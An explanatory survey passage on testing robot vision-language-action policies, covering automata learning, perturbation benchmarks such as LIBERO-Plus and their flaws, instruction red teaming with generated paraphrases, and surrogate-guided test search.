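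This is an improvement, and the idea that nothing is hidden more than four commands deep is easier to think about than a total number of states. But it is still an assumption, and Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faulty programs satisfy it.

Testers can also reduce the number of tests by assuming that some inputs don't matter. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) uses the example of a coffee machine with four inputs, one of which, tea, never does anything. For one hypothesis about the machine, the ordinary suite has 112 tests if the tester allows for two extra states. Leaving tea and espresso out of the middle part of each test reduces the suite to 12. The tester can't check from the outside that an input is irrelevant, so Kruger and colleagues mix several reduced suites and gradually favour those that have already exposed wrong hypotheses.

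A hypothesis can also help to choose tests before anyone trusts it. In *black-box checking*, a program searches the hypothesis for a sequence of inputs that breaks a stated requirement, and the tester tries that sequence on the real system. Suppose the packing robot must never push away a box with fewer than three bowls, and the current hypothesis is the machine that pushes on the third, fifth and seventh press. The search finds that five presses would send off a box with two bowls in it, so the tester presses five times. If the robot pushes on the fifth press, the tester has found a real fault. If it packs instead, the hypothesis is wrong, and L* has a new counterexample without needing a teacher.

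When the search finds nothing, the tester must go back to running a large test suite, which is the slow part. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) delays this by also searching for violations of stricter requirements, made for instance by changing "A or B" to "A and B". These violations turn up more often, and many expose errors in the hypothesis. On a simulated automatic gearbox, this made the process up to 66% faster.

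### Turning pictures into symbols

L* and the W-method need a finite list of inputs that the tester can repeat exactly. A robot arm receives a stream of camera pictures, almost no two of them identical, and responds with continuous motion. So the tester has to sort the pictures and the motions into groups. For the bowl arm, the inputs might be "plate in its usual place", "plate moved left" and "no plate", and the outputs "bowl on plate", "bowl on bench" and "arm frozen".

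Sorting discards information, and Frohme warns that the finished model may miss critical behaviour. In the session with the bowl arm, moving the plate to the left caused a failure only when a lamp put glare on that side of the bench. If the tester's symbols record the plate's position but not the lamp's direction, the arm may go to the bench in the morning and to the plate in the afternoon after the same input, "plate moved left". The observation table has only one cell for both results. The tester could easily attribute the difference to randomness or a hidden state in the robot, when the cause is a missing symbol.

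The number of tests grows quickly with the number of input symbols. Combining five lamp positions with five plate positions makes 25 inputs. If the tester allows for four extra states, going from five inputs to 25 raises the number of middles from 781 to 406,901. Testers therefore keep only the distinctions they expect to matter. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) reduce every situation to a few facts relevant to safety before learning from it. Choosing those facts requires an idea of what could go wrong, which a tester who is exploring may not have yet. L* can discover unexpected states, but the tester has to supply the inputs. In the bowl session, the tester found the lamp by looking at the overhead picture.

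### When the same input gives different responses

A real arm may succeed in four out of five rollouts that look identical. The original L* can't handle this because each cell of its table holds a single answer. Some recent black-box methods avoid the problem by assuming deterministic behaviour. *Learning from the Test* (2026) presents a tool for finding crashes and inefficient behaviour in policies trained by reinforcement learning, but it requires both the policy and its environment to be deterministic. That requirement is reasonable in many simulators but seldom for physical robots.

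The obvious remedy is repetition. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how often to repeat an action so as to see an outcome of probability p with confidence c:

repetitions = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

For an outcome that occurs one time in ten, the formula gives 22 repetitions at 90% confidence. It applies to one outcome at a time, although they describe the result as covering every possible outcome. If an action had ten equally likely outcomes, 22 repetitions would show all ten only about 30% of the time. Even at 22 repetitions, the greeting robot's 3,125 runs become 68,750, which would take 48 days at a minute each.

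Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025), in *Automata Learning*, study machines whose responses arrive after random delays. To learn the timing as well as the states, the learner must sample each transition many times. If it repeats L*'s queries, it collects far too many samples near the starting state, because every query starts there. They separate learning the states from measuring the delays, and use what the learner already knows about the states to plan efficient routes for the measurements.

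Other methods build the randomness into the model. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues use one called IOAlergia, which arranges recorded runs as a tree and counts how often each branch occurred. It then merges two points in the tree if what happened after them doesn't differ by more than chance would explain. In their study the model describes an agent's surroundings, but the same method works on the agent's own responses. Small samples rarely show a significant difference, so with few rollouts IOAlergia will tend to merge histories that lead to different behaviour. It is especially likely to do this when the only difference is a rare failure.

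The W-method doesn't yet have a full counterpart for such machines. In November 2026, Kocsis and colleagues extended it to automata that can follow several paths at once and to automata with whole-number weights. Both kinds of automata still give one definite result for each input sequence, so neither describes a robot arm that succeeds four times out of five.

### Starting the robot close to disaster

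Tappler, Cano and colleagues found a way to test a policy without modelling its states. They looked for dangerous situations in the policy's surroundings, put the policy into them and checked whether it escaped. They tested policies that had learned to play the video game Super Mario Bros.

A search program first plays the game without the policy. It tries one action after another, backing up and trying something else whenever Mario dies, until it completes the level. The states it had to back up to are *boundary states*, in which the game isn't lost but at least one available action makes losing certain. For the bowl arm, a bowl balanced on the edge of the bench would be a boundary state, since one nudge would knock it off.

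To run a test, the program replays the search's moves up to a boundary state and then hands control to the policy for 40 steps. If Mario dies within those steps, the test fails. The search got out of every one of these situations, so a failure can't be attributed to the level. The group ran each test ten times to allow for randomness.

A policy with only two moves, running and jumping to the right, failed about 10% of these tests. A policy with more moves failed about 38%, although it had trained for just as long. It did best at the boundary states early in the level, which come up most often in training. Tests that started a few steps before or after a boundary state revealed failures that tests starting exactly on it had missed. On the game's second level, the policy with two moves was again the safest, but it failed nearly every time at several boundary states.

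The search took minutes on a laptop, while training the policies took several days on a cluster. But it only finds dangers along its own route, and it has to be able to fail and backtrack thousands of times. To test a physical robot, the tester would have to search in simulation or set up dangerous situations by hand. Even a few set up by hand could be very useful, because ordinary rollouts of a competent policy rarely come near such situations. The study is from 2022, and its policies were far simpler than a VLA. Later searches often decide where to look using surrogate models, which predict failures and need little compute.

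### State machines from neural policies

Two studies from 2026 extract finite-state machines from learned controllers. Hudák and colleagues use a recurrent network trained on planning problems in which the agent sees only part of its situation. They treat the network as a black box and fit a small state machine to recordings of its behaviour. To do the fitting, they use either Alergia, the method on which IOAlergia builds, or a second network that is easy to convert into states. Another program then calculates the state machine's performance exactly, which nobody can do for the original network.

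The guarantee applies only to the state machine. If a developer replaces the network with the state machine, the guarantee covers what the robot does. For a tester who wants to know about the network, the state machine is an approximation that omits any rare behaviour the recordings missed. The exact calculation also requires a complete mathematical model of the robot's surroundings. Hudák and colleagues have one because their problems come with it, but nobody has such a model of a kitchen.

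*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses camera pictures and continuous motion, so its method is closer to what a tester of robot arms would need. A clustering program sorts the pictures and joint positions into groups, and each group becomes a symbol, so nobody has to define the symbols by hand. A small recurrent network condenses each history into a list of numbers. An extended version of L* then treats two histories as the same state if their numbers are close enough, whereas the original L* requires identical rows.

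In one task, the resulting state machine has a transition from a later state back to an earlier one, which the robot takes when it fails to insert a part. A fault that appears only from the fifth repetition could plausibly occur in such a retry loop, so a tester could block the hole and observe what the robot does on the fifth and tenth attempts.

The method is not entirely black-box, because when Pan and colleagues extract a machine from an existing policy, they reuse the part of the policy that turns images into numbers. An outside tester would need a substitute, perhaps a public image network like the one Pan and colleagues adapt when learning from human demonstrations. Their version of L* also takes its answers from a fixed set of recordings, so it can't run new experiments to resolve uncertainty.

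Pan and colleagues wanted to build a better controller. They extracted a machine from a VLA and combined it with a network that corrects its movements. Together, the two outperformed the VLA on CALVIN, a benchmark of long tasks, with 39% fewer parameters. This improvement can be a drawback for a tester, because a copy that outperforms the original has probably lost some of the original's mistakes.

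### What does the model replace?

A state in a learned machine is a set of histories after which the robot behaves the same way. It needn't correspond to anything inside the robot. If a VLA and a hand-written script gave the same responses to every sequence of inputs, L* would produce the same machine for both. That machine can replace a description of the architecture for predicting responses or choosing which sequence to try next. It can't explain why the robot responds as it does, or predict how a different policy built in the same way would behave.

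In exchange, the tester has to assume that the symbols capture everything that affects the robot, that there were enough repetitions to reveal the responses that matter, and that the robot has no more states, or no deeper ones, than the suite allows for. Experiments can disprove any of these assumptions, as the fifth wave does for the greeting robot, but by Moore's theorem they can't prove the one about states.

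That assumption is about the inside of the robot, so even a little information about the inside can save thousands of runs. If the greeting robot's maker could show that its program keeps no record of earlier commands, the tester could set m to 1 and would need only five runs instead of 3,125. The maker would also have to show that earlier commands don't affect the hardware, because the five runs would not reveal a motor that overheats on the fifth wave.

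## How do testers vary what the robot sees and is told?

Most people who test VLAs take a scenario in which the robot usually succeeds, change one feature, and count how often the robot still succeeds. This is simpler than learning the robot's states, which is difficult because camera images hardly ever repeat exactly. With enough of these counts, testers can build a rough model of failures, for example that moving the camera causes far more failures than changing the tablecloth.

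Testers call these features *factors*. For the bowl arm, they include the camera's position, the lamp, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction and the other objects on the bench. If the success rate drops from 95% to 40% when the tester moves only the camera, the move caused the drop. If the tester also dimmed the lamp, the tester can't tell which change caused it.

### Keeping the task intact

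A perturbation should leave the robot with the same task, and the task must still be possible. If the tester pushes the plate out of the arm's reach, every policy will fail, so the tester learns nothing about the one being tested. A perturbation can also change which action is correct without anyone noticing. Suppose the instruction is "pick up the bowl next to the cookie box" and the tester moves the cookie box beside another bowl. A robot that picks up the original bowl is now wrong, but the test oracle may still count it as right.

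Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, used a policy called VLA-JEPA to check that their altered tasks were possible. In each of ten simulated pick-and-place tasks, they moved the target object to five new positions, 4 to 12 centimetres from its usual place. They kept the 27 of these 50 cases in which VLA-JEPA succeeded at least 75% of the time, and ran other policies on them. With the objects in their usual places, X-VLA succeeded in 97.8% of runs and π0.5 (a successor to the π0 policy that GRASP Lab tried) in 98.2%. In the 27 altered cases, X-VLA fell to 22.1% and π0.5 only to 89.5%. VLA-JEPA had managed the same cases, so impossible tasks can't explain X-VLA's failures.

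### Seven factors and 10,030 variants

The best-known test of this kind is LIBERO-Plus. It builds on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm that many laboratories use to compare policies. The tasks come in four groups of ten, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. By 2025 several policies were succeeding more than 95% of the time, so the scores no longer separated good policies from fragile ones. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, perturbed the tasks in seven ways:

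| Factor | What changes | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The outside camera moves up to twice as far away, swings around the scene or turns by 2° to 10° | 1,599 |
| Robot start | The arm's joints begin at different angles | 1,550 |
| Instruction | A language model rewrites the sentence | 1,537 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Textures of the walls, floor or table | 1,076 |
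| Sensor noise | Blur, fog or a glass-like distortion in the pictures | 1,601 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or the target object in a new position | 1,525 |

They generated 14,000 variants and threw out those that all or most of the policies they tried could solve. This makes the remaining 10,030 more useful for distinguishing between policies, but it also means that a score on them doesn't estimate how often a change such as a new tablecloth makes a robot fail.

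Fei and colleagues ran ten policies. These are the success rates, in percent, of four of them:

| Factor changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original tasks) | 76.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Camera | 1.1 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Robot start | 4.1 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Light | 4.4 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
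| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Sensor noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |

Averaged over all ten policies, camera changes lowered performance by 62 percentage points and new starting poses by 60. No other factor lowered it by more than 40. Policies that looked almost equally good on the original tasks turned out very different. For example, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT are three points apart in the first row and 44 points apart in the second.

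### A second change nobody intended

That 44-point difference is mostly an artefact. The program that Fei and colleagues released builds each instruction from the variant's file name, which includes the perturbation settings. Ide and colleagues point out that this adds unintended text to the instruction in 8,493 of the 10,030 variants. For example, a robot that should receive only "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket" also receives something like "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". These variants therefore change the instruction as well as the factor they were meant to test. Only the 1,537 variants that rewrite the instruction on purpose avoid this fault.

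*Homeward* (2026) reports that camera scores rise when the robot receives the clean sentence. π0 goes from 14.8% to 68.0%, π0.5 from 69.4% to 76.5%, and OpenVLA-OFT from 58.2% to 62.5%. So camera changes do hurt OpenVLA-OFT, but most of π0's apparent difficulty with a moved camera came from a few stray words and numbers in the original sentence.

The effect varies a lot between policies. When Ide and colleagues removed the stray text, success rose by 17.7 to 40.8 points for SmolVLA, a small policy, depending on the group of tasks, and by up to 51.7 points for a version of it trained on LIBERO-Plus data. The other eight policies, including π0, changed by at most 8.2 points. The π0 result is hard to reconcile with the jump in *Homeward*, but Ide and colleagues' copy of π0 did much worse on the ordinary tasks than the one Fei and colleagues ran, so the two groups probably used different versions.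 *La-JEPA* (2026) reports a gain of 19.3 points for the policy Fast-WAM and at most 1.4 for several others.

Ide and colleagues then tested whether the numbers in the stray text caused the failures. In 100 variants of the Object tasks, they replaced the stray text with the same number of neutral words. The LIBERO-Plus-trained SmolVLA succeeded in 10.0% of these variants with the stray text, 62.3% without it and 11.3% with the neutral words. Almost any extra words would lower this policy's success, and on the original Object tasks, adding two neutral words cut it by 76 percentage points.

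A tester who logged the exact text reaching the robot would have found the fault on the first day. But the 10,030 variants were scored automatically, so the tests could run without anyone reading the instructions, which weakens Fei and colleagues' comparison between factors.

### Do the words matter?

Rewriting the instructions lowered the ten policies' scores by 25 points on average, a smaller drop than any other factor caused except background. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points, although some of the rewrites are very odd. In one, a plate became "the flat surface used for holding food", and the front of the stove became "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment". A person might well take the second phrase to mean the knobs, so this rewrite arguably changes the task.

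Fei and colleagues found the small losses suspicious and considered three explanations. The policy might understand paraphrases, pick out a few keywords, or work out the task from the picture and make little use of the words. They thought the second unlikely because some of the rewrites replace the keywords too.

To separate the other two explanations, they sent a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object tasks, and they report a large fall only on the Long tasks. It is strange that they report no large fall on the Goal tasks, because all ten take place in one scene and a blank instruction gives the robot no way to tell which one to do.

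Next they asked for a different object in the same scene and changed the test oracle to match. The success rate dropped almost to zero. In nearly all the rollouts they examined, the arm still carried out the old task. When they asked for the butter, for example, it put the alphabet soup in the basket. They concluded that these policies largely ignore language and connect familiar scenes to familiar movements.

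This is good exploratory testing because each result determined the next test. But the conclusion applies better to the Object tasks than to the policies in general. In six of those ten tasks, the target object starts in the same place in every standard scene, and in the other four its starting position varies by less than two centimetres. A policy can therefore learn where to reach without using the instruction. The Goal tasks do require the instruction, and rewriting it lowered success substantially there. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded with 53.2% of the rewrites on the Goal tasks, compared with 99.0% on the Object tasks.

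Ide and colleagues also swapped instructions, but in the shared Goal scene. They gave the robot the instruction for a different task and checked whether it did that task or the original one. Every policy they tried did the newly instructed task in at least 75.8% of runs, and none ever did the original task. Policies seem to follow the instruction when the picture leaves the task open, but when the picture strongly suggests one task, they usually do that task regardless of the instruction. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) likewise cautions that LIBERO's constrained scenes probably make policies look less sensitive to language than they are.

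Testers can also easily make mistakes when they change the task. LIBERO-PRO, another set of altered LIBERO tasks, includes scenarios with a new instruction and a new goal. Its released program scored the robot on the new goal but sent it the old instruction, so a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. *RageVLA* (2026) cites a rerun with the correct instructions in which π0.5's success rate on these tasks rose from 4% to 26%.

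That is still poor, even though the tasks can be done. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a scripted program that read the instruction and was given the position of every object. It completed 90 of 100 runs of the Object tasks with a new target, while π0.5 succeeded in 11%. *RageVLA*'s policy reached 96% on the same group of tasks, so learned policies can do them too.

### Switching off the cameras

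Fei and colleagues also found it suspicious that several policies lost only about ten points under changed light. They replaced every camera picture with a black frame, and success fell to nearly zero, so the policies were not just replaying a memorised movement. Then they blacked out only the outside camera and left the wrist camera on. Three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs.

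Their explanation is that a lamp changes the outside camera's picture of the whole scene much more than the wrist camera's close-up of the object. The other results support this. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which have no wrist camera, lost 72, 57 and 50 points when the light changed. The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT are better evidence because they differ mainly in the wrist camera. The version with that camera lost 11 points when the light changed, and the one without it lost 27.

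A policy that has never seen a black frame may fail because the picture is unfamiliar as well as because information is missing, so the lost points don't measure how much the outside camera contributes. The remaining successes are more informative. If an arm can finish two thirds of its tasks with the outside camera blacked out, the wrist camera must be supplying most of what it needs for them. GRASP Lab came to a similar view after covering π0's wrist camera instead, which made the robot freeze every time.

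A tester would now want to disturb the wrist camera, but LIBERO-Plus's camera variants move only the outside camera. Someone who knocks the wrist camera while cleaning the gripper could cause a failure that none of the 1,599 variants would reveal.

Fei and colleagues also split the layout factor into added objects and changes in the target object's position. Five of the ten policies lost little when extra objects appeared, but success dropped sharply when the target moved. A single layout score would have hidden this difference, and a tester relying on it would have added more clutter when moving the target a few centimetres was the more useful experiment.

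### When two changes meet

Real surroundings seldom change one factor at a time. In the session with the bowl arm, the arm missed the plate only when the plate was on the left and the lamp put glare there. A tester who started with the lamp turned away and changed one factor per test would have missed this fault, because moving the plate left would not have exposed it to glare, and the plate would have been back in its usual place when the lamp was turned toward the left.

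Fei and colleagues measured such *interactions* for OpenVLA-OFT. They took six of the factors, leaving out the instruction because they didn't trust its scores, and applied them singly and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 runs each. For any two perturbations there are four conditions: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. Imagine equal numbers of runs in all four, and pool the successes. The measure is the covariance

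Δ = p(both) − p(first) × p(second).

Here p(both) is the share of the successes that came from runs with both perturbations, p(first) is the share from runs with the first perturbation, with or without the second, and p(second) is the share from runs with the second, with or without the first.

The success rate was about 97.1% with neither the light nor the camera changed (from the main table), 82.1% with changed light, 57.3% with a moved camera and 39.65% with both. These rates add up to 276.15, so p(both) = 39.65 / 276.15 = 0.144, p(light) = (82.1 + 39.65) / 276.15 = 0.441 and p(camera) = (57.3 + 39.65) / 276.15 = 0.351. That gives Δ = 0.144 − 0.441 × 0.351 ≈ −0.011.

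The number is easier to interpret after some algebra. Δ is zero exactly when

rate with both = rate with first × rate with second / rate with neither.

If the two changes caused failures independently, light and camera together should leave a success rate of 82.1 × 57.3 / 97.1 = 48.4%. The actual rate was nearly nine points lower. Some other pairs look like this:

| Pair | Expected if independent | Actual |
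|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Background and noise | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Robot start and noise | 28.8 | 22.2 |
| Camera and robot start | 23.1 | 19.1 |
| Layout and light | 60.7 | 57.2 |

The gap is largest for background and camera position. A new background lowers performance by 11 points when the camera is in its usual place and by almost 20 when the camera has moved. A tester who changed one factor at a time would have ranked background among the least important factors.

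Δ was negative for all 15 pairs, meaning that every joint success rate was below the independent prediction. In a chi-squared test, 12 of the pairs differed significantly from independence (p < 0.05). The test is cautious because it uses only the successes. A comparison that also used the failures would put all 15 below 0.05. Differences in task difficulty give another reason to believe in the effect, because easy tasks tend to survive both changes, which pushes the joint success rate above the independent prediction.

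These are still averages, and a shortfall of nine points doesn't identify the scenes in which light and camera combine badly. Finding those scenes takes more tests. Seven factors make 21 pairs and 35 triples, not counting the choices of how far to move the camera or which way to point the lamp. At 2,000 runs per combination, the triples alone would take 70,000 runs, so many testers let a search program choose the combinations.

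### Instructions from a language model

LIBERO-Plus uses a fixed list of rewritten instructions. An earlier method, from *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024), adapts the instructions to the robot during testing. The goal is to find many different sentences that correctly describe a task the robot can do but still make it fail. "Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

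The testers gave GPT-4o, a model that can read images, a picture of the scene and a short label such as "open drawer", and asked it for instructions that people might plausibly use. GPT-4o wrote five sets of instructions, and a program kept the most varied set. The robot then tried each instruction in that set. The testers added the ones that led to failure to the next request as examples, so that GPT-4o would write more like them. They could repeat this cycle several times.

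The policies date from 2024 or earlier, so these results don't show how current ones perform. On the CALVIN benchmark, a policy called 3D-Diffuser succeeded with about 90% of the benchmark's own instructions and 53% of the generated ones. Simply rephrasing the original instructions lowered its success rate only to 66.9%. On another benchmark, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. Karnik and colleagues suspect that the drop was larger on RLBench because its training instructions came from a template, while people wrote those for CALVIN. A second policy, GR-1, also failed on many of the instructions that 3D-Diffuser failed on.

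They also asked OpenVLA to pick up a Coke can from 25 starting positions. It succeeded in 76.0% of runs with the standard sentence and 30.8% with generated ones. The failures followed no clear pattern. "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" worked, but "Navigate to the table and lift the can without knocking it over" didn't.

Some of the failures may not be the robot's fault. Another failed instruction was "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can", but the oracle counted a success only if the robot picked the can up, so a robot that grasped the can and stopped would have followed the instruction and failed the test. For a task of pushing something into a drawer, the lowest-scoring instruction on Karnik and colleagues' list was to find the drawer and open it fully. They relied on the picture, the label and the wording of the request to keep the instructions faithful to the task.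 A person reading the failed instructions would probably have removed several.

The 53% doesn't predict how the robot would perform for ordinary users either, because the method looks for sentences that cause failures. The method is useful for the sentences it finds. For example, the policy never opened the drawer when told "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself", though it could when told "Open the drawer". The training sentences contain no adverbs and never address the robot as "yourself", so the tester can check whether either of these caused the failure.

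### Rising scores on a fixed list

In the first LIBERO-Plus results, OpenVLA-OFT scored highest among the policies not trained on perturbed scenes, with 69.6% over all 10,030 variants. A year later, several policies trained only on the original tasks scored close to 90%.

*ΔWAM* (October 2026) presents a policy that learns to predict future video as well as actions. It reports a success rate of 87.8% overall, but 60.9% under camera changes and 58.4% under layout changes. The overall figure is doubtful because it should be the pooled success rate over all the variants, yet the seven factor scores, weighted by their numbers of variants, average only 82.8%. *E0.5* (October 2026) reports 88.8% and gives the count needed to check it, 8,905 successes out of 10,030. *One View, One Action* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026) reports 88.1% overall and 75.4% under camera changes.

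Totals can hide opposite weaknesses. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports almost the same total as OpenVLA-OFT, but the two policies fail in different places:

| Policy | Total | Camera | Robot start | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 |
| *Leap-VLA* | 69.2 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 |
| *ΔWAM* | 87.8 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 |
| *E0.5* | 88.8 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 98.5 |

A user should probably avoid the second row if the robot works beside a window, and the first if the camera often has to be remounted. The total doesn't show this, because it weights each factor by the number of variants that survived Fei and colleagues' filtering. The right choice for a user depends on the *operating distribution*, which is the situations the robot will encounter in use and how often each occurs.

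Policies that never trained on a perturbed scene now succeed in thousands of them, including many where every policy Fei and colleagues used to grade difficulty failed. The policy in *Leap-VLA*, which is far from the best, solves 53.3% of that hardest group. Chance has little effect on the total scores. When Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated their evaluation in *DIVA* with five random seeds, the total varied by less than half a point around 72.6%. But each evaluation runs every variant only once, so a single failure on the list may be due to chance.

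Differences between laboratories are larger. *ΔWAM* lists π0.5 at 75.4% under camera changes, while Liu and colleagues report 66.2%. Some of this gap may come from the stray text, which not every group removes. *GenPA* (2026) lists the two kinds of score separately, as "Official" and "Clean", but warns that checkpoints and settings can still differ. A gain of three or four points over a score copied from another group's table may therefore not reflect a real improvement.

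Scores also rise when developers train on the kinds of change in the list. Fei and colleagues openly trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings of perturbed scenes that differed slightly from the test scenes, for example by five degrees of camera angle. Success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The recordings didn't vary the arm's starting pose, and success when that changed rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

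A policy can get worse even while its standard test score stays perfect. Ide and colleagues gave π0.5 extra training on single tasks. On one of them, it still succeeded in every run from the standard starting scenes, but when the target was moved a few centimetres, its success rate fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

Like one of Kaner's scripts, a published list determines which faults people look for and, in time, which faults developers remove. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varies parts of the hardware set-up that LIBERO-Plus does not, such as the height of the table and how often the robot receives commands. One of the policies tested, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus data, succeeds in 96.6% of runs on the Spatial tasks with the normal set-up, but in only 58.4% after a large shift in the position of the robot's base.

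## How does an automated search choose the next test?

Moving the plate, the lamp and the camera together gives more combinations than anyone could run. An automated search runs a few scenarios and uses the results to choose the next ones. It needs no description of the people near the robot or of the robot's states. It records each scenario and its result, and many searches use these records to estimate roughly where the robot fails.

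The simplest way to choose scenarios is at random. If the bowl arm fails in 1% of the possible scenarios, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing every failure. Some of the tests will also be nearly identical, and the tester learns little more from two such rollouts than from one.

### Spreading the tests out

*Adaptive random testing*, which dates from 2001, avoids tests that are similar to earlier ones. For each new test, the program draws several random candidates and measures how far each one is from the closest test already run. It then runs the candidate with the largest distance.

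Suppose a tester moves the plate around a bench 60 centimetres square and has already tried three positions: (10, 10), (50, 10) and (30, 50). The program draws two candidates, (20, 20) and (50, 45). The first is 14 centimetres from the closest earlier test and the second is 21, so the program runs the second.

Spreading tests out makes sense if failures lie close together. In that case, if the arm succeeds with the plate in one place, it will probably succeed with the plate a centimetre away, so a test farther off is more likely to find a failure. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies that found failures close together in ordinary software.

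The survey distinguishes three patterns of failure, called block, strip and point. When the lamp stays in one position, glare covers a patch of the bench, and the plate positions that cause failure form a block. If the tester also turns the lamp, the glare moves across the bench, and the failures form a diagonal strip on a chart of lamp angle against plate position. Points are isolated failures, and adaptive random testing helps little in finding them because a success reveals almost nothing about the scenarios next to it. Huang and colleagues report that blocks and strips are more common than points.

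The tester also has to define the distance between tests. Centimetres work for plate positions, but if the object can change too, the tester must decide how many centimetres a change from a carrot to an apple should count as.

### Predicting where the robot fails

Adaptive random testing spreads tests evenly, even when earlier results suggest where the failures are. A *surrogate model* is trained on those results to predict whether the robot will fail in a new scenario. A simulated rollout can take tens of seconds and a real one minutes, while a surrogate can score thousands of scenarios in the same time.

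Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, combine a surrogate with adaptive random testing to test VLAs. Their simulated robot has to pick up one of seven objects, such as an eggplant, a spoon or a sponge. The program chooses the object, its position on the desk and its orientation. It starts with adaptive random testing and continues until it has seen at least one success and one failure. From then on, it repeats these steps:

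1. Draw a set of candidate scenes, some near earlier failures and some elsewhere.
2. Measure each candidate's distance from the closest scene already run, and rescale the distances so that the nearest candidate gets 0 and the farthest gets 1.
3. Use the surrogate to estimate each candidate's probability of failure.
4. Run the candidate with the highest score, where score = a × predicted failure + (1 − a) × distance.
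5. Add the result to the list and retrain the surrogate.

The weight a is the number of the current test divided by the total number planned, up to a maximum of 0.85. In a session of 200 tests, a is 0.1 at the 20th test and reaches its maximum at the 170th. Early tests therefore favour unfamiliar scenes and later ones favour likely failures. Two candidates show the effect:

| Candidate | Predicted failure | Distance | Score at a = 0.1 | Score at a = 0.85 |
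|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon near earlier failures | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Carrot in an untested corner | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.475 |

The search picks the carrot early in the session and the spoon late. The two would tie at a = 0.64, so the choice switches at about the 128th test.

The surrogate here is a *random forest*, which averages 150 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object is a spoon or whether it lies near the edge. Kanwal and colleagues also tried a second algorithm, which sorts the candidates from farthest to nearest and runs the first one the surrogate predicts will fail.

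They tested four VLAs, with 200 scenes per session and ten sessions for each method. These are the shares of scenes, in percent, in which each policy failed:

| Policy | Random | Adaptive random | Surrogate, sorted | Surrogate, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 | 62.8 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 68.8 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 97.5 |

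For three of the four policies, the surrogate found far more failures than either baseline. The fourth, OpenVLA, failed almost everywhere, so its failures were easy to find without a guided search. The policies were the same in every column, so the higher percentages come from the choice of scenes and don't predict how often a robot would fail in use.

Adaptive random testing beat random testing by at most 1.5 points. The small gain is not very surprising, because if a policy fails in about 36% of all scenes, an evenly spread set of tests should also fail about 36% of the time. Spreading tests evenly helps most when failures are rare and the tester wants to find the first one quickly. The original procedure measured distance only from tests that had passed, whereas Kanwal and colleagues measure it from every scene already run, so their version moves away from failures as well as passes.

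Finding more failures is less useful if they are all alike. Kanwal and colleagues measured variety in three ways: the share of the desk covered by all the test runs, the share covered by the failed runs, and the share of the seven objects with at least one failure. For GR00T-N1.6, the sorted search found about 131 failures per session and random testing about 71. Yet the failed runs covered only slightly more of the desk, 83.0% compared with 78.2% for random testing. All the runs together covered about 86%, so the failed runs could not have covered much more.

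With the sorted search, however, the share of objects with a failure fell from 95.7% to 84.8%, probably because the program kept returning to the objects that the surrogate had marked as difficult. The weighted search reached 97.1%. Keeping some weight on distance seems worthwhile, although seven objects and one task are too few to determine how much.

### Surrogates are often wrong

When failures are rare, even a good surrogate raises many false alarms. Suppose a robot fails in 14 of 1,000 scenes, and its surrogate flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes as likely failures. The tester then gets about 110 flagged scenes, and the robot fails in only 11 of them.

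Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, measured this problem on three simulated systems: a parking car, a walking humanoid and a car that follows a road. Earlier surrogates for such systems used only the starting conditions and the final result. *DreamTest* learns a *world model*, which predicts step by step what the system will observe and do next. For a new parking layout, it generates several possible attempts and averages their predicted chances of failure.

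Each method proposed 50 tests, and Xu and colleagues counted how many produced failures that were not already on record. In the parking task, random proposals found 0.5 new failures on average. The best search with *DreamTest* found 14.5, and the best with an older kind of surrogate found 11.2. More than two thirds of the best search's proposals still produced a success or a known failure.

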